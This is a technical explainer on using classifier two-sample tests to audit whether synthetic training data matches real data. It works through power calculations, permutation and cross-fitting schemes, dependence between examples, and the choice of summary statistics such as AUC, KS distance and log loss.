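# Classifier Two-Sample Tests for Auditing Synthetic Training Data

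## What does it mean for synthetic data to match real data?

A classifier two-sample test (C2ST) tests whether two collections of data come from the same source. An analyst trains a classifier, a model that sorts examples into classes, to tell the two collections apart. If it sorts new examples better than chance, the collections probably differ. In an audit of synthetic training data, one collection contains real records and the other contains records from a generative model. The auditor wants to know whether the synthetic records can replace the real ones in training a new model.

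Synthetic data is artificial data produced by a "purpose-built mathematical model or algorithm" for some data science task, according to a Royal Society and Alan Turing Institute definition quoted in *Addressing the Challenges in Using Synthetic Data for Health Research*. The generator has usually learned from real data and imitates it. For example, a synthetic patient record lists an age, a sex and a series of diagnoses but doesn't describe a real person.

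Developers generate synthetic text mostly because they need more text. Language models learn from trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words), and *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling* (Yu and Xiong, 2026) says that human text now falls far short of what larger models need. *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues, 2026) says synthetic data is a standard component of language model training because usable web text is running out. The *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (Sirovatka, Jaghouar and colleagues, 2026) says the data company DatologyAI generated over 8 trillion synthetic tokens for Arcee AI's Trinity models, about 6.5 trillion of them by rewriting web pages. DatologyAI picked good documents and had them rephrased as question-and-answer pairs, in a more instructional style, or in a denser form.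 Trinity Large, an open-weight model, then trained on 17 trillion tokens from a 20-trillion-token mix.

Privacy is often the motive for synthesising tabular data. A bank cannot give its customers' records to every firm that wants to test a money-laundering detector, so the UK's Financial Conduct Authority and its partners built a synthetic dataset, described in *Synthetic Data and Anti-Money Laundering* (Gosland, Mueller and colleagues, 2026). The team took anonymised bank data, added artificial laundering patterns (such as payments split up to stay under a reporting threshold), and ran a generator that adds controlled randomness so that nobody can trace a record back to a customer. Health researchers have other motives too. *Translation readiness of model-based synthetic tabular data in healthcare*, a review of 37 studies, found that the most common was enlarging a dataset to improve a model,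 while others were simulating trials and correcting bias.

Whether the synthetic bank data matched the real data depends on what "match" means. The team found that its statistics differed little from those of the source. But some synthetic customers had an implausible number of accounts, branch identifiers were inconsistent, and there were oddities in the currencies. The generator also produced each transaction independently, so it could hardly reproduce behaviour that spans a sequence of payments.

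### The two-sample problem

In the strict statistical sense, synthetic data matches real data when both come from the same probability distribution. Suppose each real record is a random draw from a distribution P, which gives a probability to every possible record, and each synthetic record is a random draw from a distribution Q. The auditor has only the two sets of records, and the two-sample problem is to decide from them whether P = Q. For the two to be equal, they must agree on averages, rare cases, and every combination of values. In *On Multivariate Goodness-of-Fit and Two-Sample Testing*, Friedman (2003) says that an ideal test should reject equality whenever P and Q differ in any way, as the samples grow without limit.

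Two samples will differ even if they come from the same source. So the auditor starts from the *null hypothesis* that the real and synthetic data have the same distribution (P = Q), and works out how often chance alone would produce a difference at least as large as the one observed.

Suppose a single yes/no column records whether a bank customer opened the account online, and the answer is yes for 50 of 100 real customers and 62 of 100 synthetic ones, a gap of 12. The *p-value* is the probability that chance would produce a gap of 12 or more, in either direction, if the true rate were one half in both distributions, and here it is about 10%.

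Before looking at the data, the auditor should have chosen a *significance level*, the largest risk she will accept of a *false alarm*, which means rejecting the null hypothesis when it is true. The usual level is 5%, and here it requires a gap of at least 15, which chance produces about 4% of the time. A gap of 12 is too small, so she does not reject the null hypothesis.

She may still be wrong. Suppose the generator's true rate is 60%. With 100 records on each side, a gap of 15 or more then occurs only about 26% of the time. This is the test's *power*, the probability that it rejects when the distributions differ. The other 74% of the time, she makes the opposite error, a *missed difference*. With 1,000 records on each side, the threshold becomes a gap of 45, and the power against the same generator rises above 99% because she has more data.

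Very large samples cause a different problem. Friedman points out that null hypotheses are seldom strictly true, so with enough records a good test will reject the null hypothesis over a difference too small to matter.

### Columns that match one at a time

The bank example checked one column. Many evaluations run the same check on each column separately, which can fail completely.

A customer dataset might have one yes/no column for whether a customer has a mortgage and another for whether the customer makes mortgage payments. In the real data, half the customers have a mortgage, and exactly those customers make payments. In the synthetic data, half have a mortgage and half make payments, but the generator filled in the two columns independently.

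| Mortgage | Payments | Share of real records | Share of synthetic records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 50% | 25% |
| Yes | No | 0% | 25% |
| No | Yes | 0% | 25% |
| No | No | 50% | 25% |

Each column's distribution on its own, called its *marginal* distribution, is 50/50 in both datasets. Because the marginals are equal, an auditor who checks the columns separately has no difference to find, however many records she examines. Yet half of the synthetic records describe customers who cannot exist in the real data, because they either pay off a mortgage they do not have or have a mortgage and pay nothing.

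In practice, synthetic data can match each column of the real data but miss the relationships between columns. *Beyond Marginals* (Gupta, Dey and Dwivedi, 2026) lists column-only evaluation first among the gaps in current practice. In its example, a generator reproduces a company's overall salary distribution but gives engineers and administrators the same range of pay, when real engineers earn $120,000 to $200,000 and administrators $50,000 to $90,000. *Measuring the Dependency Gap* (Zhang, 2026) uses the example of fraud, where a new account and a large transaction are each unremarkable alone but together often indicate fraud.

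Shuffling each column of a table separately preserves every marginal distribution but removes every relationship between columns. Zhang trained models on tables shuffled this way and tested them on real records. The F1 score for the rarer class dropped by 0.38 to 0.61. This score runs from 0 to 1 and falls when a model misses rare cases or mislabels ordinary ones as rare. Shuffling is an extreme case, and the modern generators in the same study lost far less of the structure between columns. How much they lost did not predict how well models trained on their output performed.

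Checking pairs of columns catches the mortgage problem. *Benchmarking Synthetic Tabular Data* (Sidorenko, Platzer and colleagues, 2025), from the synthetic data vendor MOSTLY AI, presents an evaluation framework that scores each column and then each pair. But pairwise checks can miss relationships among three or more columns. Zhang uses the classic counterexample, the "exclusive or". The first two columns record separate tosses of a fair coin, and the third is yes exactly when those two differ. Any two of the three columns look like independent coin tosses, although any two determine the third. A generator that tossed three separate coins would pass every pairwise check, but half of its records would be impossible.

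In *High-Fidelity Synthetic Data Replicates Clinical Prediction Performance in a Million-Patient Diabetes Cohort*, Ortuño, de la Oliva Roque and colleagues (2026) generated synthetic medical histories from the records of nearly a million people with diabetes. Models trained only on the synthetic histories predicted kidney disease about as well as models trained on real ones. But when the researchers analysed men and women separately, they found inconsistencies that the standard metrics had missed. Many of those metrics compare only one column or one pair of columns at a time.

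### Why more columns make the problem harder

If comparing single columns and pairs is not enough, another option is to compare every combination of values at once. This works well for three yes/no columns, which have only eight combinations, because a chi-squared test can compare the counts in each one. But twenty yes/no columns have 1,048,576 combinations, and a sample of 10,000 records can cover at most 1% of them. Unless the records cluster, most of the occupied combinations will hold a single record, either real or synthetic. Two samples of real data would look much the same. Friedman says the usual tests rapidly lose power as the number of measured attributes grows because every finite sample is sparse in a space with many dimensions. This is commonly called the curse of dimensionality.

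Tests for numerical columns have a similar difficulty. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, a standard choice for one column, finds the number for which the share of real values below it differs most from the share of synthetic values below it. This requires the values to have an order, and records with fifty columns have no single natural order.

An auditor can avoid the ordering problem by measuring the gap in average value for each column, in units of that column's sampling noise, then adding up the squared gaps. But this test loses power as matching columns are added. Suppose only one column differs, by three units of noise. A test of that column alone, at the 5% level, has a power of about 85%. Adding nine independent columns that match perfectly reduces the combined test's power to about 50%, and adding 99 reduces it to about 16%. The difference is the same size in each case, but the matching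 columns add random noise to the total, so the threshold has to be higher.

A better test would concentrate on the columns and combinations of columns where the real and synthetic data differ, but the auditor does not know in advance which ones. Friedman proposed training a classifier to learn this from the data and reduce each record to a single score, so that the auditor again has only one column to compare.

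### Three samples

An audit with a two-sample test involves three samples: the real data used to train the generator, a reference sample of real data from the same source that the generator never saw, and the synthetic data. Ortuño and colleagues, for instance, trained their generator on 80% of the real patients and held out the other 20%. They repeated this with five different splits to check that the results did not depend on one particular split.

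An auditor tests whether P = Q by comparing the synthetic data with the reference sample. If the auditor used the generator's training data instead, a generator that had memorised its training records would appear to match the real data very well. Such a generator adds no new information, and if the records describe people, it discloses those records. Meehan, Chaudhuri and Dasgupta (2020), in *A Non-Parametric Test to Detect Data-Copying in Generative Models*, observed that a model that reproduces its training set, or slight variations on it, passes most of the tests then in use.

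Adding the reference sample does not fully solve this problem, because the copied records were fair draws from P and, as a group, resemble any other real sample. To detect copying, the auditor needs to compare the synthetic, training and reference samples together. Meehan and colleagues measure the distance from each synthetic record to its nearest neighbour in the training data, and do the same for each reference record. With a good generator, a random synthetic record is further from the training data than a random reference record about half the time. A figure well below half means the synthetic records are too close to the training data. Because a generator can also copy in one region and do badly in another, making the two faults cancel in the overall figure, Meehan and colleagues divide the space into cells and test each one separately.

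*Holdout-Based Fidelity and Privacy Assessment of Mixed-Type Synthetic Data* (2021) applied the same idea to tables that mix numbers and categories. Sidorenko and colleagues state the rule that synthetic records should be as close to the training records as held-out real records are, but no closer. They also use the held-out records as a benchmark for fidelity. Their accuracy score cannot reach 100% in practice because even two real samples would differ slightly, so the sensible target is the score that fresh real data would get.

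The choice of reference sample also determines P, which can be awkward for text. DatologyAI deliberately rewrote web pages as questions and answers. A test against the original pages would first detect the new format, which the developers already know about. The bank data, by contrast, was meant to resemble its source, so a detectable difference may be a fault.

### When outputs become training data

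A small mismatch may do little harm in one dataset but could do more under recursive training, which means training successive models on data that include the outputs of earlier ones. Each round of producing data with a model and training the next model on it is a *generation*. *Model collapse* is the loss of rare cases, diversity or accuracy over generations. For example, if one real record in a thousand belongs to some unusual category, a random sample of 1,000 records will contain no records from that category about 37% of the time. A model that learns only from that sample gets no information about the category, and neither does any later model that learns only from its outputs. Researchers disagree about how serious this is in practice, where developers can keep adding real data. A test on 1,000 real and 1,000 synthetic records would have almost no power to detect that the category had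 gone.

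## How is a classifier turned into a statistical test?

A discriminator, the classifier that tells real records from synthetic ones, gives each record a score. To turn the scores into a test, the auditor needs to summarise them in one number and know how large that number would be by chance if both samples had the same distribution.

### Friedman's procedure

Friedman's original procedure has five steps:

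1. Pool the real and synthetic records.
2. Label each record with the sample it came from.
3. Train a classifier to predict the label from the record.
4. Use the classifier to give every record a score, which here means its estimate of the probability that the record is synthetic.
5. Compare the scores of the real records with those of the synthetic records, using an ordinary test for a single column of numbers, such as the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test.

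The discriminator's scores reveal the difference in the mortgage example, where each column matched on its own but the combinations did not. With enough training data, the discriminator gives a score of 1 to any customer with a mortgage but no payments, or payments but no mortgage, because only synthetic customers have those combinations. The other two combinations are twice as common in the real data as in the synthetic data, so they get a score of 1/3. Every real record therefore scores 1/3, while half of the synthetic records score 1.

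Friedman expected the choice of one-dimensional test to matter little and the choice of classifier to matter a lot.

### Accuracy on held-out examples

Lopez-Paz and Oquab (2016), in *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests*, studied a simpler version. They pool equal numbers of examples from the two samples and label each one 0 or 1 according to its sample. They shuffle the pool and split it into a training set and a test set. They train the discriminator on the training set only and measure its accuracy on the test set, classifying an example as "synthetic" if its score is above 1/2. They calculate a p-value from this accuracy.

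The test examples play no part in training, so it is easy to work out how many the discriminator would get right by chance. If the null hypothesis is true, a record carries no information about its label, so any answer the discriminator gives is right with probability 1/2. If the n test examples are also independent, the number of correct answers follows the binomial distribution for n tosses of a fair coin, written Binomial(n, 1/2). This holds for any kind of data and any discriminator. A bad discriminator reduces the test's power but does not make false alarms more likely.

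The equal numbers of real and synthetic test examples matter. If 70% were real, a discriminator that called everything real would be 70% accurate without having learned anything.

For large n, accuracy under the null hypothesis approximately follows a normal distribution with a mean of 1/2 and a variance of 1/(4n). This is because accuracy is the average of n answers, each scored 1 if correct and 0 if wrong, and under the null hypothesis each score has a mean of 1/2 and a variance of 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4.

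Suppose the discriminator is right on 540 of 1,000 test examples, an accuracy of 0.54. Under the null hypothesis, the standard deviation of the accuracy is the square root of 1/4,000, or about 0.0158. The observed accuracy is 0.04 above one half, which is z = 0.04/0.0158 ≈ 2.53 standard deviations. The probability of an accuracy at least this high by chance, the p-value, is about 0.006, so an auditor testing at the 5% level rejects the null hypothesis. The p-value is one-sided because only an accuracy above one half suggests that the discriminator has found a difference.

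### How many test examples are enough?

At the 5% level, the auditor rejects the null hypothesis when the accuracy is more than 1.645 standard deviations above one half. With 1,000 test examples, the threshold is about 52.6%.

To find the power, suppose the discriminator's true accuracy, the share it would get right in an unlimited supply of new examples, is 1/2 + ε. Its measured accuracy then varies around 1/2 + ε with a variance of about (1/4 − ε²)/n. The power is the probability that the measured accuracy exceeds the threshold, which Lopez-Paz and Oquab give as

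power ≈ Φ( (ε√n − z/2) / √(1/4 − ε²) )

Here Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x, and z is 1.645 for a test at the 5% level. For a true accuracy of 0.54 and 1,000 test examples, the power is about 81%.

Solving for n gives the size of the test set an auditor needs. For 80% power at the 5% level, that is about 620 examples if the true accuracy is 0.55 and about 15,500 if it is 0.51. The required number is roughly proportional to the inverse square of the advantage over guessing, so an advantage five times smaller requires about 25 times as many examples. The best discriminator for the mortgage data labels all the real records and half of the synthetic ones correctly, so it is right 75% of the time and about two dozen test examples are enough.

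These figures don't include the training set. As Lopez-Paz and Oquab point out, each example can be used for training or testing, but not both. More training examples may raise the true accuracy, especially for a flexible discriminator that can learn complicated patterns, but they leave fewer examples for testing whether that accuracy is above chance.

### Why not score the training examples?

Friedman's procedure, as listed above, scores the same records that the discriminator trained on. This uses all the data, but the binomial distribution and the standard tables for one-dimensional tests no longer apply.

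An extreme case is a discriminator that finds the most similar record in its training set and copies that record's label. Each training record is most similar to itself, so the discriminator's accuracy on the training set is 100% unless the data contain exact duplicates. On 1,000 training examples, the formula above would give z ≈ 32 even if the two samples came from the same source. Less extreme discriminators also fit some accidental patterns in their training data, so they separate the training records better than new ones. Chen and Lei (2026), in *Evaluating Black-Box Classifiers via Stable Adaptive Two-Sample Inference*, call this reuse of the data "double dipping".

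Friedman's remedy was a permutation test. Many times over, the auditor randomly shuffles the labels among the records, trains a new discriminator on the shuffled labels, scores the records again and recalculates the test statistic. If the null hypothesis is true, the original labels are no different from a random shuffle, so the original statistic should not stand out from the shuffled ones. Each new discriminator can fit accidental patterns as easily as the first, so the shuffled statistics are inflated in the same way as the original.

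Suppose the auditor shuffles the labels 999 times, and 12 of the shuffled statistics are at least as large as the original. The original counts as one of the 1,000 statistics, so the p-value is 13/1,000, or 0.013.

A permutation test prevents excess false alarms, but it can still miss real differences if the statistic is bad. The discriminator that copies labels is 100% accurate on its training records for the original labels and for every shuffle, so the p-value is always 1, however different the samples are. Rosenblatt, Benjamini and colleagues describe this problem in *Better-Than-Chance Classification for Signal Detection* (2016) for data with many measurements per example, where training accuracy can be near 1 under any labelling and the test's power tends to zero. Measuring accuracy on held-out examples is therefore usually better, even with a permutation test.

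Ramdas, Singh and Wasserman (2016), in *Classification Accuracy as a Proxy for Two Sample Testing*, describe two ways to shuffle labels when some examples are held out. The auditor can keep the trained discriminator and shuffle only the test labels, or she can shuffle all the labels and retrain each time. They prefer retraining because, in their view, it tests whether any discriminator trained in this way would beat chance, while shuffling only the test labels tests whether this particular one does. They had no formal analysis to support the preference and expected the practical difference to be minor. Both methods control false alarms if the examples are independent, but shuffling only the test labels requires training one discriminator instead of a thousand, which is often reason enough to choose it when the discriminator is a large neural network.

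A more recent method, *Conformal C2ST* (2025), also avoids retraining. It converts the scores of any classifier, even a weak or overfitted one, into p-values. This works because if an example comes from the same distribution as a comparison set, its score is equally likely to take any rank among the set's scores. One version gives exact p-values for samples of any size, but its extra power depends on a ready supply of additional samples, which not every application has.

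### Single splits and cross-fitting

A single split wastes data. With 2,000 pooled examples split equally, the discriminator trains on only 1,000 and is tested on the other 1,000. The result also depends on the split, so two auditors with the same data can reach different conclusions. An auditor who tries several splits and reports only the most significant result will raise too many false alarms.

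*Cross-fitting* uses every example for both training and testing. The auditor divides the pool into, say, five equal parts, called folds, then trains a discriminator on four and tests it on the fifth. She repeats this until each fold has been the test set once, then averages the five accuracies. All 2,000 examples count towards the result, and each discriminator trains on 1,600. In *Training and Testing with Multiple Splits*, Fava (2025) calculates that, for large samples, splitting the data once into equal halves gives an estimate with twice the variance of cross-fitting. He recommends using a small number of folds and repeating the procedure with new random folds as many times as computing resources allow, so that the result depends less on any one division of the data.

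But the 2,000 answers are no longer independent, so the auditor can't treat them as separate coin tosses. With five folds, any two discriminators share three quarters of their training data, and each example tested in one fold helps train the discriminators for the other four. An unusual record can therefore affect the answers in every fold.

*Biased binomial assessment of cross-validated estimation of classification accuracies* (2014) reports simulations on random data in which accuracies from cross-validation, where each fold is held out in turn for testing, did not follow the binomial distribution, but the permutation test was unaffected.

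Many researchers still ignore the dependence. Zeng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Widespread use of invalid statistical tests in biomedical machine learning*, examined 210 studies from high-impact journals that used cross-validation to compare models, and found that 97% used tests that assume independent folds. In their simulations, the two most popular tests raised false alarms about 19% of the time, instead of 5%, after one round of ten-fold cross-validation. With 30 rounds, the rate was 77%, because the tests treated each repetition as new evidence. These simulations compared two models, so the rates may differ for a single discriminator tested against chance.

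The safest solution is to run the whole procedure inside a permutation test. For each shuffle of the labels, the auditor retrains all five discriminators and recalculates the average accuracy. Rosenblatt and colleagues also assign the examples to new folds after each shuffle, because shuffling upsets the balance of real and synthetic examples in each fold. With five folds, 999 shuffles plus the run on the original labels require training 5,000 discriminators. That is easy with small decision trees but rarely practical with a neural network that processes long documents.

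Statisticians have also looked for formulas that avoid this problem. *General Frameworks for Conditional Two-Sample Testing* (2024) proves, for a related problem, that a cross-fitted accuracy statistic approaches a normal distribution under the null hypothesis. Chen and Lei prove a similar result for a statistic that compares the ranks of the scores. Their proof requires a stable discriminator, meaning one whose scores barely change when one training example is replaced. Fava needs a weaker condition, that the trained model converges, however slowly, to some limit as the data grow.

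But Fava warns that the normal approximation can fail when this limit is a constant. This is a problem for an auditor because the correct score is 1/2 for every record when real and synthetic data have the same distribution. Chen and Lei also assume that scores don't bunch together at one value, although they suggest breaking ties at random. A permutation test is therefore safer than these formulas for testing exact equality. If retraining takes too much compute, a single split chosen in advance is also safer than the formulas.

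### Examples that are not independent

Even with a single split, the test assumes that examples are independent, which is often false for training data. A developer may take ten outputs from one prompt or rephrase one web page in several styles. Real data also contains groups of related examples, such as repeated visits by one patient or many copies of one press release.

Groups like these can leak information from the training set to the test set. Suppose a developer gives a generator 100 prompts on obscure subjects and takes ten outputs from each. Suppose also that the generator is perfect, meaning that a single output from a randomly chosen prompt has the same distribution as a real document. If the auditor randomly splits the 1,000 outputs in half, almost every test output will share a prompt with outputs in the training set. A discriminator can then learn the 100 subjects and label anything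 about them synthetic. Few real documents will be about those subjects, so the discriminator may be right nearly every time even though the generator is perfect.

Schreiber and Krekelberg (2013), in *The Statistical Analysis of Multi-Voxel Patterns in Functional Imaging*, demonstrated this with simulated brain scans. The simulated activity was pure noise, unrelated to the two conditions the classifier had to tell apart. But scanners measure blood flow, which changes slowly, so measurements taken close together were similar, and they usually belonged to the same condition. Average accuracy was well above 50% when they assigned individual time points at random to the training and test sets, but it fell to 50% when they kept each continuous block of measurements together.

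Keeping groups together in the split prevents the leak, but the auditor can still overestimate how much evidence she has. Suppose her 1,000 test examples form 100 groups of ten, and the discriminator gets each group either all right or all wrong. She then has only 100 independent answers. If the null hypothesis is true, the accuracy will exceed the 52.6% threshold about 31% of the time, instead of 5%. Even a correlation of 0.1 between answers in the same group raises the false alarm rate to about 12%.

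Shuffling individual labels doesn't solve this problem, because it breaks up the groups. The shuffled accuracies then vary less than the original accuracy, which makes an ordinary result look exceptional. Schreiber and Krekelberg found too many false alarms when they shuffled individual labels, and the correct rate of 5% when they shuffled whole blocks. In the same simulations, a binomial test that counted ten rounds of cross-validation as separate evidence had a false alarm rate of 16%, even though the split had kept the blocks together. *Discriminative calibration* (2023), a paper on checking the output of statistical simulations, describes the closest parallel to several outputs from one prompt. Its examples come in batches, and shuffling labels across batches gave invalid p-values, while a shuffle that preserved the batch structure gave valid ones.

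How an auditor should shuffle the labels depends on how the data were produced. If each prompt is the opening of a real document, it has a real continuation as well as synthetic ones, so she can keep all of a prompt's continuations on the same side of the split and shuffle the labels among them. If a prompt has only synthetic outputs, she has to keep their labels the same as each other when she shuffles. This works only if the real data come in similar groups, because ten outputs from one prompt are not interchangeable with a single real document. If the real data don't come in such groups, the simplest solution is to keep one output per prompt.

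Near-duplicates with a common origin, such as copies of one press release on twenty websites, belong in the same group. But a generator whose distribution is too narrow may produce the same record in several independent draws, and this is a real difference that the test should detect. Lopez-Paz and Oquab note that a large enough sample would reveal a generator that had memorised its training data, because some unique records would appear several times in its output but not in the reference sample. An auditor who removed every near-duplicate from the synthetic data would remove this evidence.

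### Early benchmarks

Lopez-Paz and Oquab tested two simple discriminators, a neural network with a single hidden layer of 20 units and a classifier that labelled each example by a vote among its nearest neighbours in the training set. They first drew both samples from the same normal distribution, with between 25 and 10,000 examples in each. Over 100 repetitions at each size, no test's false alarm rate exceeded 5% by more than random variation would explain.

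They then compared a normal distribution with a Student's t distribution, which has a sharper peak and heavier tails. They rescaled both to have the same mean and variance, so a test could tell them apart only by shape. In one set of experiments, they used 2,000 examples per sample and varied the shape of the Student distribution. In another, they fixed the shape at three degrees of freedom, far from normal, and varied the sample size. They ran each setting 100 times.

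The Kuiper test, a relative of Kolmogorov–Smirnov that works only on a single column, missed the fewest differences. The neural network and the mean embedding (ME) test, which compares the samples at a few chosen locations, missed only slightly more. The Wilcoxon–Mann–Whitney test did worst, as expected, because it compares average ranks and these were equal. The problem was fairly hard for a classifier, since with three degrees of freedom even the best possible one would be right only about 59% of the time. By the power formula, it would need about 180 test examples for 80% power.

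The other main experiment used 5,903 articles from the machine learning conference NIPS (now NeurIPS), published between 1988 and 2015. The task was to distinguish between articles on Bayesian inference, deep learning, learning theory and neuroscience. Lopez-Paz and Oquab tested at the 1% significance level and averaged the results over 500 trials. The table shows how often the neural network and three of its six rivals rejected the null hypothesis. Two of these three rivals use maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which compares how similar examples are within and between the samples. The quadratic version compares all pairs of examples, and the linear version saves time by comparing only some pairs.

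| Articles compared | Test size | Neural network | ME, optimised | MMD, quadratic | MMD, linear |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian v. Bayesian | 215 | 0.2% | 1.2% | 2.2% | 0.8% |
| Bayesian v. deep learning | 216 | 100% | 95.4% | 90.6% | 26.2% |
| Bayesian v. learning theory | 138 | 100% | 99.0% | 100% | 23.8% |
| Bayesian v. neuroscience | 394 | 100% | 100% | 95.2% | 97.2% |
| Learning theory v. deep learning | 149 | 100% | 95.6% | 87.6% | 50.0% |
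| Learning theory v. neuroscience | 146 | 100% | 96.0% | 100% | 53.8% |

In the first row, both samples come from the same category, so every rejection is a false alarm. The neural network had the fewest false alarms of the four and detected the difference in every trial of the other five comparisons. These differences were large, though, because articles on different subjects use different words. On a similar task with photographs of facial expressions, the neural network had a power of 99.7%, compared with 100% for two other tests.

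Later experiments were less favourable to classifier tests. In *Two-sample test based on Self-Organizing Maps*, Álvarez-Ayllón, Palomo-Duarte and Dodero (2022) compared them with two methods that need no train-test split. Their own method arranges all the records on a two-dimensional grid and compares the two samples' counts in each cell, and the other is a permutation test based on nearest neighbours. One task was to distinguish a full catalogue of astronomical objects from a subset with clearer measurements. With larger samples, the two unsplit methods missed few differences, while the two classifier tests still missed many. The classifiers had default settings, so better tuning might have helped. The new method also did better on another subset of the same catalogue, where Álvarez-Ayllón and colleagues suggest that the classifier tests may have lost power because they had to set aside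 some data for testing.

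## Which single number should summarise the classifier's scores?

Accuracy has a simple null distribution, but it reduces every score to right or wrong. Other statistics use more of the information. To compare them, suppose a discriminator gives these scores to ten held-out examples:

| Source | Scores |
|---|---|
| Real | 0.20, 0.30, 0.40, 0.45, 0.60 |
| Synthetic | 0.35, 0.48, 0.55, 0.70, 0.80 |

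An audit needs far more than ten examples, but with ten it is easy to check the arithmetic by hand.

### Four statistics on the same ten scores

With a cut-off of 1/2, the discriminator correctly classifies four real examples and three synthetic ones, so its *accuracy* is 0.70. The binomial p-value is about 0.17.

The *AUC* is the probability that a random synthetic example gets a higher score than a random real one, with ties counted as half. The auditor estimates it by comparing every synthetic score with every real score. The synthetic score is higher in 20 of the 25 pairs, so the AUC is 0.80. The count of 20 is the Mann–Whitney statistic, and dividing it by the number of pairs puts it on a scale from 0 to 1.

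If the null hypothesis is true, any five of the ten scores are equally likely to be the synthetic ones. There are 252 ways to choose five, and 19 of them give an AUC of 0.80 or more, so the exact one-sided p-value is 19/252, or about 0.075. For larger samples without ties, the AUC under the null hypothesis approximately follows a normal distribution with a mean of 1/2 and a variance of

(r + s + 1) / (12rs)

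where r and s are the numbers of real and synthetic test examples. With 500 of each, an auditor testing at the 5% level rejects the null hypothesis if the AUC is above about 0.530.

The *Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) distance* is the largest gap between the shares of real and synthetic scores below any one cut-off. Here it is 0.60, at a cut-off of 0.46, where four fifths of the real scores but only one fifth of the synthetic scores are below the cut-off. Of the 252 choices, 45 give a gap at least this large in the same direction, so the p-value is 0.18. The standard two-sided test also counts gaps in the other direction, which doubles the p-value to 0.36.

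Many programs for the KS test assume that ties are rare, but a small decision tree may produce only a few distinct scores. Weisser and Williams (2016), in *Machine learning and multivariate goodness of fit*, recommend a permutation test when there are many ties.

The fourth statistic is the *difference in mean log-odds*. The log-odds of a score s is ln(s/(1 − s)), which is 0 at a score of 1/2 and grows without limit as the score approaches 1. The mean is 0.35 for the synthetic examples and −0.49 for the real ones, a difference of 0.83. Cheng and Cloninger (2019), in *Classification Logit Two-sample Testing by Neural Networks*, prove that under the null hypothesis this difference approaches a normal distribution with a mean of zero. Its variance depends on the discriminator, so they find the threshold by shuffling the test labels a few hundred times. In the example, 14 of the 252 choices give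 a difference of 0.83 or more, so the p-value is 0.056.

### What accuracy discards

If the auditor finds every p-value by shuffling labels, accuracy provides the weakest evidence of the four on these ten scores, with a p-value of 66/252, or 0.26. This is because accuracy treats a synthetic example as equally correct whether it scores 0.55 or 0.80, and as equally wrong whether it scores 0.48 or 0.35. *Learning Deep Kernels for Non-Parametric Two-Sample Tests* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2020) argues that ignoring the classifier's confidence in this way greatly increases the variance of the statistic.

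Accuracy also depends on whether 1/2 is a good cut-off. If the discriminator had output the square of each score, all the real examples would score below 1/2, but so would all the synthetic ones except the last, and accuracy would fall to 0.60. The AUC and the KS distance would not change, because squaring keeps the scores in the same order.

Log-odds have the opposite weakness, because a single overconfident mistake can outweigh all the other scores. If the synthetic example with a score of 0.35 had scored 0.001 instead, the difference in mean log-odds would fall from 0.83 to −0.42, which would give no evidence that synthetic examples score higher. The AUC would fall only from 0.80 to 0.72, and accuracy would stay at 0.70. A score of exactly 0 or 1 makes the log-odds infinite, so an auditor has to cap the scores.

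### Accuracy and total variation distance

Accuracy measures, in a precise sense, how far apart the real distribution P and the synthetic distribution Q are. A p-value does not, because it depends on the sample size. The *total variation distance* between P and Q is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to any one event. It is 0 if P and Q are equal and 1 if they never produce the same record.

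A discriminator that gives verdicts divides all possible records into two sets. Let A be the set that it calls synthetic. It is right about a share Q(A) of synthetic records and a share 1 − P(A) of real ones. Its *balanced accuracy*, the average of these two shares, is

½[Q(A) + 1 − P(A)] = ½ + ½[Q(A) − P(A)]

The best discriminator chooses A to make Q(A) − P(A) as large as possible, and that maximum is the total variation distance. So

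best possible balanced accuracy = ½ + ½ × total variation distance

In the mortgage example, the best A contains half of the synthetic records and none of the real ones. The distance is therefore 0.5, which agrees with the best accuracy of 75%.

The total variation distance between the real and synthetic distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to any one set of examples. A discriminator picks out one such set, the examples it labels real, so twice its true balanced accuracy, minus 1, is a lower bound on the distance. With equal numbers of real and synthetic test examples, ordinary accuracy equals balanced accuracy, so an accuracy of 0.70 suggests a distance of at least 0.40. With only ten examples, though, the true accuracy could easily be 0.50, so an auditor should calculate the bound from the lower end of a confidence interval.

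The KS distance is closely related to the total variation distance, because "the score is above 0.46" is also an event. If a discriminator's scores are the true probabilities, the two distances are equal with unlimited examples, and the best cut-off is 1/2. But in a small sample the KS distance is too high on average, because it uses whichever cut-off best separates that particular sample. With five scores in each group, the one-sided version averages 0.31 even when the null hypothesis is true.

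The best discriminator's AUC determines the total variation distance, d, only within a range, because the AUC can be anywhere between ½ + d/2 and ½ + d − d²/2. If the best discriminator has an AUC of 0.80, d is between about 0.37 and 0.60.

### Log loss and Jensen–Shannon divergence

Discriminators usually learn by minimising *log loss*, which is also a possible test statistic. For a synthetic example with score s the loss is −ln s, and for a real one it is −ln(1 − s). A discriminator that always outputs 1/2 has an average loss of ln 2, or 0.693. Confident mistakes produce large losses, such as 6.9 for a real example with a score of 0.999.

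Log loss has no standard null distribution, so the auditor again shuffles the test labels. The resulting p-value is exactly the same as for the difference in mean log-odds. Moving the synthetic label from one example to another changes the total loss by the difference between the two examples' log-odds, so the shuffles fall in the same order under both statistics.

The advantage of log loss is that it also gives a lower bound on a distance, the *Jensen–Shannon divergence*. Let p and q be the probabilities that the real and synthetic distributions give to a record. The divergence is

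JSD = ½ × (average of ln[2p/(p + q)] over real records) + ½ × (average of ln[2q/(p + q)] over synthetic records)

It is 0 when the distributions are equal and ln 2 when they never overlap. With logarithms to base 2, the maximum is 1.

With equal numbers of each kind, the true probability that a record is synthetic is q/(p + q). Log loss is lowest on average when every score equals this true probability. Putting those scores into the formula for log loss gives the terms of the divergence without the factors of 2, and restoring the factors adds ln 2. So

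lowest possible log loss = ln 2 − JSD

Every other discriminator has a higher expected loss, so ln 2 minus a discriminator's expected loss is at most the divergence. In the mortgage example, the correct scores of 1/3 and 1 give a log loss of 0.477, so the divergence is 0.693 − 0.477 = 0.216. A discriminator with less extreme scores of 0.4 and 0.9 would be just as accurate, but its log loss would be 0.511, which gives a lower bound of 0.182.

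*Synthetic Tabular Data Validation* (Apellániz, Jiménez and colleagues, 2024) uses a small neural network to estimate the same divergence between real and synthetic tables. Its estimator is algebraically equal to ln 2 minus the log loss, so it also tends to understate the divergence when the network scores records it was not trained on.

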